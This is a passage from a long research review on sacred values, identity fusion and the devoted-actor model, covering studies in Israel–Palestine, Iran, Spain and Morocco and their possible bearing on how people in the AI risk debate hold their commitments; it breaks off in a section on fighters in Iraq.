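# Sacred values, identity fusion and commitment to causes: the devoted-actor research and the dispute over AI risk

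## What is a sacred value, and how do people react when asked to trade one?

A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to exchange for any amount of money or other material goods. It need not be religious. A stretch of land, a national right or the life of a child can all be sacred. Since the 1990s psychologists and anthropologists have studied how people react when asked to give up such a value. The anthropologist Scott Atran and his colleagues later combined this work with the psychologist William Swann's research on people who feel at one with a group or a cause. Both lines of research suggest that people in these states resist bargaining and will make large sacrifices. The question here is whether people who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) are in the same states, and whether those states stop anyone from changing their mind when new evidence arrives.

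Three overlapping groups matter most in that argument. The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, campaigners, funders and laboratory staff who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. They disagree on methods, with some campaigning for a halt and others working inside the companies that build the systems. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to do the most good per unit of money or time. It supplies much of AI safety's funding and staff, although many of its members work on other causes, such as global poverty. AI optimists hold that companies and researchers should build AI fast, or release it openly. Those who make speed itself the aim are called accelerationists.

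### Sacred values, strong preferences and moral convictions

The best-known definition of a sacred value comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock and four co-authors. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) described it as a value to which a moral community gives "infinite or transcendental significance", so that its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods. The paper's examples include fundamentalists' faith in God, racial equality, and the radical libertarian's commitment to individual autonomy. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca had earlier described much the same thing in individuals, calling it a protected value. In *Protected Values* (1997), they defined it as an absolute value that a person resists trading off, particularly against economic values, and proposed that it expresses a rule about actions rather than their consequences. Atran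 (2016), in *The Devoted Actor*, kept the refusal of material exchange and added that people cannot separate such values from their sense of who they are. That addition is open to question, since people can refuse to sell their vote at any price without thinking of voting as part of who they are. The experiments below mostly measure only the refusal.

A strong preference, unlike a sacred value, has a price, even if the price is very high. A family may turn down several offers for a house it loves and then accept one that would pay for a child's medical treatment.

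Sacred values are harder to distinguish from moral convictions. A moral conviction is an attitude that its holder experiences as a matter of right and wrong, not of taste or prudence. Moral conviction concerns the kind of reason a person has, whereas sacredness concerns what the person would accept in exchange. Someone can believe that factory farming is wrong and still vote for a law that permits some of it in return for large gains elsewhere. Sheikh, Ginges and Atran noted the similarity in *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict* (2013) and wrote that nobody had yet studied it empirically.

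In a brain-imaging experiment, *The price of your soul*, 43 people chose between paired statements of personal values and could then auction their answers. The researchers counted an answer as sacred when its owner would not sell it. Participants gave "right or wrong" as their reason for 73.2% of the sacred choices and 27.8% of the others, so the two categories overlap heavily but are not the same. Most answers sold for one dollar or were not for sale, with few in between, which would be surprising if a sacred value were merely an expensive preference. However, the sums in a laboratory auction are small, and an offer of a million dollars might have produced different results.

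### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

Tetlock and colleagues sorted trade-offs by the kinds of values in conflict. A routine trade-off sets one ordinary good against another, as when a person pays someone to clean a house. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against a material good, as when a person buys a vote or the right to adopt an orphan. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another, as when a hospital has one liver and two dying children who need it.

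Tetlock and colleagues compared reactions to routine and taboo purchases among 127 undergraduates, whom they recruited between 1991 and 1994 from campus political groups ranging from libertarians to Marxists. The students judged five ordinary purchases and nine that American law forbade or restricted, including organs, votes, jury trials and someone else's time in jail. On a seven-point index of moral outrage, which combined anger, harsh judgements of character and a wish to break off contact, the taboo purchases averaged 4.48 and the routine ones 2.68. Libertarians barely reacted to either. The group comparisons are rough, with only 12 libertarians and 14 Marxists in the analysis, but they fit the idea that what counts as taboo depends on the community. The researchers also asked for volunteers to oppose a fictitious ballot measure that would legalise the sale of adoption rights. Mainstream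 liberals and conservatives were more willing to help after reading the list of taboo purchases than before, by about one point on a seven-point scale, an effect the researchers call moral cleansing.

In the second experiment, 228 people judged Robert, a hospital manager. In one version he could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old named Johnny or keep the money for equipment and salaries. In another he had one liver and could save either Johnny or a six-year-old. The researchers also varied whether Robert decided quickly or after long thought. In the money version, observers felt more outrage when he found the decision difficult (4.48) than when he found it easy (3.23). In the version with two children, they felt less outrage when he found it difficult (3.18) than when he found it easy (4.37). Observers treated weighing a child's life against a budget as an offence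 in itself, and they thought worse of Robert the longer he took, even if he ended up saving Johnny. When he had to choose between two children, they saw long thought as a sign of wisdom.

A delay to advanced AI can be a tragic or a taboo trade-off, depending on how people describe it. Suppose someone fears that AI could cause mass death but also expects it to speed up the search for cures. Delay may then prevent a catastrophe, but patients whom an earlier cure would have reached may die. The choice is tragic because lives are at stake on both sides. It becomes taboo if someone describes it as human survival against the revenue of AI companies, or, from the opposite direction, as making the sick wait so that certain workers can keep their salaries. According to Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, people respond to taboo trade-offs with outrage but often acquiesce once someone presents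 the same exchange as routine or tragic.

### How researchers measure sacredness

Most surveys use a question that Baron and Spranca devised, in which participants choose from a short list of answers about an action that would violate the value. In a survey of Iranians about their country's nuclear energy programme, for instance, participants could say that stopping the programme definitely needed to happen, that they did not object, that it was acceptable only if the benefits were great enough, or that Iran should not do it however great the benefits. The question does not specify a sum, so the last answer rules out a trade for any amount. Researchers classify only the people who choose that answer as holding a sacred value.

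Sheikh and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,200 Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza a stricter form of the question, in which the final option rules out compromise however great the benefits or losses. Of the participants, 78% chose that option for the right of return (the claim of refugees and their descendants to go back to former homes in what is now Israel), 86% for Palestinian rights over Jerusalem and 91% for protecting the family. When nearly everyone chooses the same option, the question can't distinguish between people, so the researchers had participants rank eight values against one another. Sacred values ranked only half a place higher on average than the rest.

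The same survey tested whether other people's opinions could shift the answers. Before the questions, some participants thought about how strongly Palestinians support the right of return or control over their own borders and airspace, and others thought about Israel's rejection of those claims. Neither reminder changed the proportion who called the values sacred. Sheikh and colleagues also report that holders of sacred values were less open to social influence than other participants. The pressure was mild, though, because nobody told participants that their own side was ready to give the value up. A stronger test would check whether they would still refuse the exchange if everyone else in their group agreed to it.

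In a follow-up to the auction experiment six to fourteen months later, 96.4% of the sacred answers were the same, a higher rate than for answers participants had been willing to sell.

### Money and symbolic concessions in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict

The most influential experiments took place outside the laboratory. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) embedded them in surveys of 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Every participant opposed the compromises under discussion. Ginges and colleagues called participants moral absolutists if they also ruled out any such compromise however great the benefit to their people. Moral absolutists made up 46% of the settlers on giving up part of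 the Land of Israel, 54% of the students on both Jerusalem and the right of return, and around 80% of the refugees on the right of return.

Participants then read a hypothetical peace deal. The researchers randomly gave a third of each sample the bare deal, a third the same deal with a material benefit added, and a third the same deal with a concession by the other side on something that side held sacred. They designed this concession to bring no practical advantage. Each sample saw two kinds of deal, and the table shows one for each sample.

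| Sample | Compromise in the deal | Added benefit | Symbolic concession by the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to the right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The United States and European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
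| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

People with a strong preference against compromise behaved as an economist would predict. They were less angry about a deal, and less inclined to support violence against it, when it came with a benefit. Absolutists responded to the added benefit with more anger and disgust, and more support for violent opposition. The same pattern appeared in a second pair of deals for settlers and refugees, where the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity instead of cash.

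The symbolic concession softened the absolutists. Among the students it multiplied the odds of intense anger and disgust by 0.518, which is to say that it roughly halved them. Among settlers it multiplied the odds of intense support for a violent response by 0.25. Among refugees it multiplied the odds of reporting joy at the news of a suicide attack by 0.519. Participants did not think that the concession made the deal more likely to succeed, so a calculation about the chances of peace does not seem to explain their change of mood. (Whether negotiators can make use of such concessions is a separate question.)

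Participants were randomly assigned to read different deals, so the study supports a causal claim about the deals. The evidence that sacredness itself caused the reaction is weaker, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to hold land sacred. Absolutists may also have been more religious, hostile or suspicious than their neighbours, and any of those traits could produce the reaction. Sheikh and colleagues later wrote that material incentives over the right of return had backfired both among people who called it sacred and among those who did not. If so, whether a person calls a value sacred in a survey may matter less than the value's standing in their community, the factor Tetlock had emphasised.

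Material benefits also still have some value in that conflict. In a more recent study, *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians evaluated 256 possible deals. Both groups valued 55 of them above the status quo, and the deals they liked best brought tangible improvements to daily life, such as freedom of movement and prisoner releases. The same deals also included symbolic terms, such as access to holy sites for everyone and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. However, population averages can hide an absolutist minority, which may decide whether a deal survives.

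### Iran's nuclear programme

Jerusalem has been holy for a very long time, so a technology that became sacred to some people within a few years is a more useful precedent for a dispute over AI. Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009), in *Emerging sacred values*, found a first sign of this in Iran, where some people treated the nuclear programme as sacred and disapproved more of deals to end it when the deals included money. The sample was small, and the questions did not separate nuclear energy from nuclear weapons.

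In a larger survey, reported in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (2010), Dehghani, Atran and colleagues questioned 1,418 Iranians about nuclear energy and another 579 about nuclear weapons. The energy programme was sacred to 14% of the first group, and the weapons programme to 13% of the second. Each participant read one of three deals. In the basic version, Iran and Israel would both give up their programmes and surrender their facilities to the United Nations. A second version added $40 billion for Iran, and a third added the threat of further sanctions if Iran refused. Participants said how far they would approve of the deal and how angry they expected the Iranian people to be.

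The money and the threat had similar effects, so the researchers combined the results. Among people who held nuclear energy sacred, either addition lowered approval and raised the anger they predicted. Neither made a difference among everyone else, whereas in the settler experiments money won over the non-absolutists. The researchers also asked how misleading each deal seemed. The backfire remained when they took those answers into account, which counts against the idea that participants were only reacting to a suspected trick.

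There was no backfire for nuclear weapons. Dehghani and colleagues explain the difference by noting that participants were more likely to connect energy than weapons with national value, religious duty and the respect of other countries, and that the government said it was pursuing only energy. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence that people reacted differently to the two programmes is thin. Only 75 participants held the weapons programme sacred, too few to detect a subtle effect, and the direct comparison between the two surveys was not statistically significant for anger (p = 0.067) or approval (p = 0.55).

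The sample also has limits. The researchers recruited online, and 83% of the energy group were men, 76% had a degree and only 56% lived in Iran. Across both surveys, sacred values were more common inside the country (15.4%) than abroad (10.0%), and more common among people who were religious and felt close to the regime. Within those limits, the survey shows that a new technology can become a sacred value for a minority, who need not be the people who work on it. The parallel with AI may be limited, however, because Iran's nuclear programme was a national project under foreign pressure, while private companies build most AI.

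### Do professed absolutes hold?

Tetlock and colleagues themselves warned in a footnote that what a community proclaims about a sacred value is an expressed preference, which its members' actual choices may contradict. Baron and Leshner (2000) took this doubt further in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, probing such proclamations in seven small experiments of 46 to 63 people each, on subjects such as child labour, the felling of old forests and the dumping of rubbish in rivers.

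In the first experiment, participants judged 57% of the situations unacceptable whatever the benefit. The interviewer then asked them to imagine a benefit that would make these situations acceptable. They could do so for about half of them, but withdrew only about one in ten of their original judgments. Another experiment put the challenge in writing and left some items unchallenged for comparison. The share of items treated as protected values fell from 48% to 34% when participants had to think of counterexamples, and stayed at about 46% when they did not.

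The probability of harm mattered more. Baron and Leshner asked people to act as a regulator who must approve or reject a genetically engineered wheat, with possible harms ranging from stomach aches to deaths and extinctions. Some participants said that they would accept the wheat only if there were no harm, or not even then. In those cases, they nevertheless approved it 43% of the time when the chance of harm was one in ten million and the benefit was certain, and 7.5% of the time when the chance of harm was one in ten. Baron and Leshner concluded that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". The effect of probability bears directly on the dispute over AI, which is largely about the size of a probability. A person who says that no benefit could justify a risk to all human life may mean any risk at all, or only a risk above some unstated size, and the standard question does not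 distinguish between the two.

Another weakness in this research is that results can depend on how the question is asked. People with protected values are supposed to care little about quantity, so that losing two species is as bad as losing twenty. In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Daniel Bartels and Douglas Medin gave 74 students the case of a dam that threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it would save them but kill some other species downstream. Half the students named the largest downstream loss at which they would still open the dam. The more protected values these students held, the smaller the loss they would accept (a correlation of −0.57). The other half answered yes or no at a series of levels, from two species to eighteen. In this group the relation reversed (+0.38), and students with protected values looked more attentive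 to numbers than anyone else. Bartels and Medin suggest that the first wording draws attention to the killing and the second to the net result. They compare this to selling an heirloom: a person may hate to sell it at any price, but once the sale is decided, respect for the heirloom demands the best price possible. Medin also co-authored the settler experiments and the Iran surveys, so this doubt came from one of the researchers behind the sacred-values work.

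Atran's group has several replies. *Reframing Sacred Values*, by Atran and the political scientist Robert Axelrod, draws on random samples of people caught up in a conflict, whereas Baron and Tetlock relied on American students who had volunteered. A student who has never thought about lead pipes may well give up an absolute on reflection, but a settler whose home is at stake has probably already reflected on the matter. Sheikh and colleagues report that the backfire effect has also appeared in Indonesia, over Islamic law, in India, over the Babri mosque and Kashmir, and in Iran, though members of the same circle of researchers did most of this work. They add that people have burned themselves alive and risked their families for a nation or a god, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that anyone can talk them out of their values. Brain scans of supporters of the militant group Lashkar-et-Taiba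 loosely support this view. In *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, a region associated with deliberate control was less active when they made decisions about sacred values than about others, and the researchers take this as consistent with less weighing of costs and benefits.

The best reply is that Atran claims only that people will not exchange a sacred value for material goods, and much of the flexibility seen in the laboratory involved no material goods. The dam problem, for example, weighs fish against fish. When Baron and Leshner's participants thought of counterexamples to their own protected values in the written experiment, 20 were of the same kind (lives for lives, species for species) and nine involved a different good. These like-for-like trades are tragic trade-offs, which nobody in this literature expects people to refuse. Ginges and colleagues found that their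 own absolutists also softened when the other side gave up something sacred.

This does not account for the wheat experiment, in which some of the benefits were plainly economic and people who had ruled it out still approved when the probability of harm was low enough. The peace-deal experiments also did not probe participants' answers as Baron and Leshner did. Participants reacted to one hypothetical offer on one occasion, and nobody asked the absolutists to imagine a benefit that would change their minds, or gradually lowered the stakes to see when they would stop refusing. Atran and his colleagues have also become more willing to accept a role for calculation. *What Sustains Wars*, a recent restatement of their position, acknowledges that competition for power and resources may involve a good deal of it, alongside the commitments that money cannot buy.

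## What is identity fusion, and what does it predict?

People can be deeply committed to a cause without holding any of its values sacred. One such commitment is identity fusion, the feeling of being one with a group, leader, value or cause. Fused people feel that they and the group make each other stronger, and they care about what happens to it as much as what happens to themselves. Swann and the Spanish psychologist Ángel Gómez began to develop the idea in 2005, with the 2001 attacks on the World Trade Center and the 2004 Madrid train bombings in mind. They wanted to explain why some people kill or die for a group, so most of the early research concerns violence. Researchers have since extended the theory to peaceful attachments, including attachments to causes, so it can also be applied to people who argue about AI.

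### How fusion differs from group identification

Psychologists who study groups distinguish the personal self, made up of qualities such as shyness or stubbornness, from the social self, made up of memberships such as being a Spaniard or a Democrat. The standard account of group identification, the ordinary sense of belonging to a group, comes from social identity theory. In the classic form of that theory, the more people think of themselves as members, the less they think of themselves as individuals, until they see themselves as interchangeable with everyone else in the group.

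Swann, Gómez and colleagues (2009), in *Identity Fusion*, argued that losing sight of one's individuality in a group could not produce extreme sacrifice. People in that state may follow orders well, but they lack the initiative for extraordinary acts, which a typical member by definition does not perform. In fused people, the personal self stays active and motivates them to act on the group's behalf. Swann and colleagues gave the example of a Canadian who recognises that she has a lot in common with other Canadians but feels no emotional connection to Canada. She would score high on identification and low on fusion. Someone else might feel fused with a group that embodies his ideals, despite having little in common with its members.

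Swann, Klein and Gómez, in *Comprehensive Identity fusion theory (CIFT)*, a 2024 revision of the theory, define fusion by two features, porous borders and reciprocal strength. Porous borders means that fused people know where they end and the group begins, but experience the boundary as one that feelings and obligations can cross, so an insult to the group hurts as an insult to them would. Reciprocal strength means that fused people draw strength from the group and also feel responsible for making it strong, whereas people who merely identify with a group, according to the theory, value it largely for what it does for their self-esteem.

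Identity fusion differs most from the classic version of social identity theory, which held that the personal self fades when people join a group. Many researchers in that tradition no longer believe this, which makes the two theories harder to tell apart.

### Circles and statements

Swann and colleagues first measured fusion with five pictures, each showing a small circle for the self and a larger one for the group. The overlap between the circles increases from none to complete across the five. Of 200 Spanish students who described their relationship with Spain, 40.5% chose the picture with the small circle wholly inside the large one, about twice the rate in an American sample. Swann and colleagues classed people as fused only if they chose this picture, because answers clustered at two separate points on the scale instead of around an average, which they took as a sign that fusion is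 a distinct state. Researchers now commonly treat fusion as a matter of degree, according to *Fusing concept to theory* (Newson, Cunliffe and Whitehouse, 2025).

Another study of 251 students found that fusion with Spain had almost no relation to fusion with family, friends, religion, a sports team or a political party (correlations ranged from −.08 to .10). This counts against the idea that certain people fuse with any group they belong to.

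Gómez, Brooks and colleagues (2011) then introduced a verbal scale of seven statements. Some express oneness, such as "I am one with the group". Others express mutual strengthening, such as "I make my group strong" and "I am strong because of my group". The scale predicted support for extreme acts better than the pictures did, and researchers can adapt it to almost any target by replacing the word "group".

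When 1,000 people answered the fusion statements together with an identification scale, the two sets of items formed separate clusters. It is less clear how closely the scales correlate. Swann, Klein and Gómez report correlations of .26, .56 and .23 between the verbal fusion scale and three identification scales. The 2009 paper gives the same three figures, from samples of the same size, for the pictorial scale, so they probably belong to that measure. The highest, .56, is for Fred Mael and Blake Ashforth's scale, the one researchers use most often when they compare identification with fusion.

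### Flattery, dodgeball and sprints

If fused people's personal and social selves are connected, disturbing one should affect the other. Swann and colleagues tested this with 602 Spanish students, who first listed five of their own faults, most often shyness, insecurity and stubbornness, and described how these affected their behaviour. The students also completed the pictorial measure, which classed 237 of them as fused with Spain. Four or five months later, the researchers told them that another participant had read their descriptions and guessed at their faults. They told some students, chosen at random, that this person had identified four of the five faults, and the rest that the person had identified only one and had otherwise formed too favourable an impression.

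The inaccurate feedback was flattering, but Swann's earlier research had found that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when that view is unfavourable. All the students then rated statements about fighting and dying for Spain, such as whether they would sacrifice their life to save another member of the group. Fused students who had received the inaccurate feedback were more willing to fight and to die than fused students whose self-image had been confirmed. The feedback made no difference to students who were not fused. A second experiment found the same pattern when the evaluator came from another European country, so the students were not simply reacting to a misjudgement by a fellow Spaniard.

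On average, the fused students still rejected the statements, but less firmly than the rest. On a scale from −3 (total disagreement) to 3 (total agreement), they averaged −1.96 on the fighting items and −0.67 on the dying items, against −2.38 and −1.26 for the other students. Even so, the experiment shows that doubts about one's own character, which had nothing to do with Spain, could increase loyalty to Spain.

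Physical exertion had a similar effect. Swann, Gómez and colleagues (2010) reasoned in *Identity Fusion and Self-Sacrifice* that a raised heart rate increases people's readiness to act, and that fused people would direct this energy towards the group. They had some pupils at a Madrid high school play dodgeball for five minutes before answering questions, while others went straight to the questions. Anyone hit by the ball switched teams, which made the game less competitive. Heart rates rose from 75 to 105 beats a minute among the players and stayed in the low seventies among the others. About a third of the 245 pupils were fused with Spain. Among the fused pupils, those who had played endorsed fighting and dying for Spain more strongly than those who had not. The game made no difference among pupils who were not fused.

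Dodgeball is a group activity and might have encouraged pupils to think in terms of "us" and "them", so in the next experiment 190 pupils ran sprints alone. Exertion again increased support for extreme acts only among fused pupils, and only on behalf of the group with which they were fused. Pupils fused with Spain became more willing to fight for Spain but not for Europe, and pupils fused with Europe showed the reverse. Only 5.8% of the sample, or about 11 pupils, were fused with Europe, so the result for them is based on very few people.

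In two further experiments on an exercise bicycle, the researchers measured actual behaviour, though the acts were modest. Exertion led fused participants to donate more of their own money to needy Spaniards and to race a computer figure representing Spain at a higher speed.

In all these experiments, the researchers randomly assigned the feedback or the exercise, but not how fused participants were. The results show that fused people respond differently, but don't prove that fusion is the reason. Later experiments addressed this by raising fusion directly, and participants whose fusion rose also became more willing, by their own account, to fight and die for the group.

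### The meta-analysis

*How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations* (Varmann, Kruse and colleagues, 2023) combined 90 studies with 106 effects and 36,880 participants. It covered support for fighting, dying and other sacrifice, for extreme collective action such as violent protest, and for hostility towards other groups. The average correlation with fusion was .50 (95% confidence interval .46 to .53). This is a strong relationship by the usual standards of psychology, though fusion scores account for about a quarter of the variation in people's answers.

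The results also varied widely, and about 90% of that variation reflected real differences between the studies, not chance in the choice of participants. The correlation was .17 in the only British study and .74 in two Italian ones, and it was somewhat weaker in older samples. Country, type of group, scale and outcome left most of the variation unexplained, so nobody can confidently apply the average of .50 to a new group. The sample of countries is also narrow, with 64 of the 106 effects coming from Spain and 21 from the United States.

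Publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results, does not seem to have produced the correlation. A statistical correction lowered it only to .46, and the 28 unpublished reports the researchers collected gave results similar to the published ones. Varmann and colleagues warn that the correction can be inaccurate when studies vary as much as these do, so the unpublished reports are better evidence.

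The case that fusion predicts more than ordinary identification is weaker. Over all the studies, identification had a correlation of .37 with the same outcomes, clearly below fusion's .50. But the gap appeared only in published studies (an estimated difference of .24), not in unpublished ones (−.01). The 30 studies that measured both states in the same people give a fairer comparison, and fusion again had the higher correlation, .48 to .37. In these studies the gap did not differ significantly between published and unpublished work, although the test was fairly close to the threshold (p = .084).

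In Varmann and colleagues' meta-analysis, the verbal fusion scale did not predict extreme outcomes significantly better than Mael and Ashforth's identification scale, and the pictorial fusion scale did worse than four of the five identification scales. The paper offers two explanations. Mael and Ashforth's items include "When someone criticises [group], it feels like a personal insult", which comes close to describing porous borders, so their scale may measure something like fusion. Alternatively, fusion may be strong identification, and the verbal scale may predict well because its wording is more extreme. The data don't show which explanation is right. Gómez co-wrote the meta-analysis, which makes the admission more credible. Newson and colleagues cite the same meta-analysis as support for treating fusion and identification as distinct, but it leaves that question more open than they suggest.

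Whether fusion is distinct from identification matters less to the dispute over AI than it may seem. Even if fusion were only a very strong form of identification, a high score would still show that a person takes the group's fortunes personally, but it would not justify placing that person in a separate psychological category.

### Intentions and actions

Most studies in the meta-analysis asked people what they would do. People can say in an online questionnaire that they would die for their country without risking anything, and researchers cannot ethically test whether they mean it. Most of the studies also measured fusion and the outcome at the same time, so a third factor, such as growing up in a nationalist family, could have produced both. Varmann and colleagues conclude that the average correlation is probably inflated.

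In field research, imprisoned jihadists reported higher fusion and more costly sacrifices than Muslims imprisoned for crimes unrelated to terrorism. But researchers measured the jihadists' fusion only after they had acted. Swann, Klein and Gómez themselves suggest that extreme acts may strengthen fusion, since people infer their attachments partly from what they have done.

Two cases of peaceful behaviour avoid this problem, because the outcome in each was something people actually did, and it came after the fusion. After a trophy hunter killed Cecil the lion, thousands of people donated to the conservation organisation WildCRU, and people who felt strongly fused with Cecil were more likely to have donated nine months later. Gómez, Chinchilla and colleagues (2020), in *Recent advances, misconceptions, untested assumptions, and future research agenda*, also describe research in which students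 strongly fused with their university were more likely to still be enrolled up to a year later. Giving money and staying enrolled are closer than fighting to what most campaigners do.

Fusion is linked with violence mainly when fused people believe that their group is under threat. The standard questions are about defending the group. The link also appears to depend on whether people think violence is justified. In one set of studies, fusion predicted violence only among participants who already thought violence defensible, and Swann, Klein and Gómez expect that fusion with a pacifist group would have little relation to violence, or even a negative one. High fusion scores among AI campaigners would therefore suggest persistence and sacrifice, but would indicate a risk of violence only if the campaigners also saw an imminent threat and thought force justified. Many of them do see a threat,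 so it is more useful to ask whether they think force is justified.

### Fusion with values, causes and leaders

*When group membership gets personal* (Swann, Jetten and colleagues, 2012), the original statement of the theory, dealt mainly with groups. These ranged from local ones, such as families and work teams, to nations, whose members feel like relatives although most have never met. The 2024 revision gives equal standing to fusion with individual people, values, ideologies and causes. On this account, a person can be fused with liberty as others are with a country, and will make sacrifices for it without belonging to any organisation that promotes it.

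Much of the evidence comes from cases where several targets compete or combine. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Spaniards who felt fused with Ukraine, with freedom or with President Zelenskyy were more willing to fight for Ukraine or for freedom, and each attachment predicted this independently of the other two. Imprisoned jihadists reported stronger fusion with their religion than with Muslims as a group, and more willingness to make sacrifices for it. In American politics most of Donald Trump's supporters were more loyal to him than to the Republican Party, whereas Hillary Clinton's supporters felt more fused with the Democratic Party than with her. Someone who studies a movement therefore needs to ask separately about its aim, its leaders and its members, since devotion to one may not extend to the others. (Whether fusion or sacredness is the better predictor of sacrifice is a separate dispute.)

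Swann, Klein and Gómez propose that three properties make a target easier to fuse with. Clarity means that the target is well defined, like patriotism but unlike happiness. Consistency means that it keeps providing what attracted people to it. Some imprisoned jihadists said they had joined for the movement's professed values and left when they saw how its members behaved. Congruence means that the target fits the person's other attachments, so fusing with a religious group is easier for someone already fused with its god. This can produce clusters of fusion, in which a jihadist may feel one with Islam, the prophet and other fighters, and each attachment supports the others.

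The proposal is plausible, but researchers have hardly tested it. Applied to AI safety, it suggests that people should fuse more readily with the aim of preventing catastrophe, which is fairly clear, than with the movement, whose members disagree on methods. A survey could test this prediction by asking people how fused they feel with each.

The wider definition also has drawbacks. The meta-analysis covered only fusion with groups and individual people, so its average correlation is not direct evidence about fusion with causes or values. Gómez and colleagues acknowledge that the processes behind fusion with a group may differ from those behind fusion with something else. The idea of reciprocal strength is also harder to apply to a value. A campaigner can strengthen a group by recruiting members, but it is less obvious what it means to make freedom strong, and a person who agrees that they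 do so might mean it only as a figure of speech.

### How lasting is it?

According to the 2012 theory, fusion is irrevocable because renouncing a group that has become part of who someone is comes close to renouncing oneself. The evidence was that strongly fused people kept roughly the same rank order over several months, with correlations between earlier and later scores of .61, .59, .62 and .54. Correlations of that size indicate considerable stability, but many people could still have changed places, and the rank order would stay the same even if everyone's fusion fell by the same amount.

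Alexandra Vázquez, Gómez and Swann followed Spaniards' reactions to three damaging events: a corruption scandal in the royal family and two separatist efforts by a prosperous region. Average fusion with Spain declined afterwards, but only in people's feelings about Spain as a whole. Their feelings about fellow Spaniards and their willingness to fight and die for the country did not change. This suggests that someone could lose faith in an organisation and still make sacrifices out of loyalty to the people in it.

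Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from these results. In the meta-analysis, Varmann and colleagues presented the Spanish studies as support for irrevocability, because the people who were most fused before the events tended to remain so afterwards. A year later, the revised theory cited the same studies as a reason to abandon the claim, and Swann, Klein and Gómez now write that it "was too strong". Newson and colleagues still listed irrevocability as a principle of fusion in 2025, and wrote that research had not yet shown how a person might effectively de-fuse.

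Laboratory evidence explains some of this disagreement. Asking people to recall an experience that made them question their relationship with their group lowered how fused they felt at that moment, but not how fused they felt in general. One longer study changed the general feeling by leading people to believe that other group members saw them as they saw themselves, but it raised fusion and did not try to lower it. Swann, Klein and Gómez say that people's rank order in that study remained stable, but the correlations between scores before and after were only .39 without the treatment and .43 with it. These are lower than in 2012 and suggest that people's relative positions shifted a good deal even without the treatment.

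Swann, Klein and Gómez suspect that changes in fusion produced in the laboratory wear off within days or weeks, and that dissatisfied fused people often try to reform the group before they consider leaving it. Both ideas seem likely, but few studies have followed the same people long enough to test them. Accounts of former jihadists show that some people do leave, often after betrayal or mistreatment by their own side.

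## What makes someone a devoted actor?

Atran uses the term devoted actor for someone who holds a value sacred and is fused with a group that shares it. He hypothesizes that such a person will make serious sacrifices and take extreme action to protect the value, whatever the apparent risks or rewards.

Atran expects sacredness and fusion to interact, so that together they raise willingness to sacrifice by more than the sum of their separate effects. He expects this mainly when people believe the value is under threat. He also holds that this willingness does not depend on calculating costs, benefits and chances of success. Most of the field studies test the interaction, and far fewer test the claim about calculation.

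### Morocco and Spain

*Empirical Evidence for the Devoted Actor Model* (Sheikh, Gómez and Atran, 2016) reports the first direct test, for which the researchers interviewed 260 people in July 2014 in two Moroccan neighbourhoods with a history of militant jihad. Jemaa Mezuak, in Tetuan, was home to five of the seven main plotters of the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Sidi Moumen, in Casablanca, was the source of bombing campaigns in 2003, 2005 and 2007. The researchers counted sharia (Islamic law) as sacred for anyone who said that delaying its full imposition was unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. They used the overlapping circles to measure participants' fusion with friends they considered brothers and sisters. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, whether they would lose their job or income, go to jail, use violence, let their children suffer physical punishment, or die to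 defend sharia.

In Sidi Moumen, fused participants were more willing to make these sacrifices than the rest, and the gap was wider among those who held sharia sacred (p = .02 for the interaction). Only participants who were both fused and held sharia sacred averaged above the midpoint of the scale. Among fused participants, those who held sharia sacred scored 1.79 points higher on willingness to use violence and 1.49 points higher on willingness to die. Support for militant jihad followed the same pattern, but the evidence is weaker than the reported p < .01, because the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about p = .047.

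Participants in Jemaa Mezuak agreed so strongly with the statements that their scores barely differed, so the interaction comes from about 130 people in the other neighbourhood, Sidi Moumen. Only 9% of the women there were fused with their friends, against 51% of the men, so the result is weak evidence about women. Participants were also not asked whether their friends cared about sharia, so Atran's later description of those friends as "Islamist comrades" goes beyond the data.

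Sheikh and colleagues followed this with an online experiment on 644 Spaniards. They counted democracy as sacred for the 23% who would not publicly say, for any amount of money, that they were giving it up. Participants were randomly assigned to write either about how the Islamic State and al-Qaeda interpret sharia, as a reminder of a threat, or about how they had heard of the study. After the reminder, people who held democracy sacred and were fused with close friends were the most willing to make sacrifices for it. Without the reminder, neither sacredness nor fusion made a difference, because hardly anyone was willing to sacrifice anything. The paper's closing claim that fused people are more willing even without a threat contradicts this result. Atran's group found the same pattern among 816 Spaniards, using fusion with Spain and a reminder of the Madrid bombings.

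The random assignment supports the claim that threat matters, but not the claim that sacredness or fusion caused the response. Only about one in ten Spaniards in the first sample both held a sacred value and were fused with a group, so the key comparison involves a few dozen people. Atran notes in *What Sustains Wars* that even the most willing Spaniards averaged below the midpoint of the willingness scale.

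### Fighters in Iraq and Libya

In early 2016 Atran's group questioned 56 fighters who had faced the Islamic State at the village of Kudilah in northern Iraq. They were 19 Peshmerga (soldiers of the Kurdish regional government), 17 Kurds in the Iraqi army and 20 Sunni Arab militiamen. All of them held at least one value sacred and were fused with at least one group, so the study compares devoted actors only with one another.

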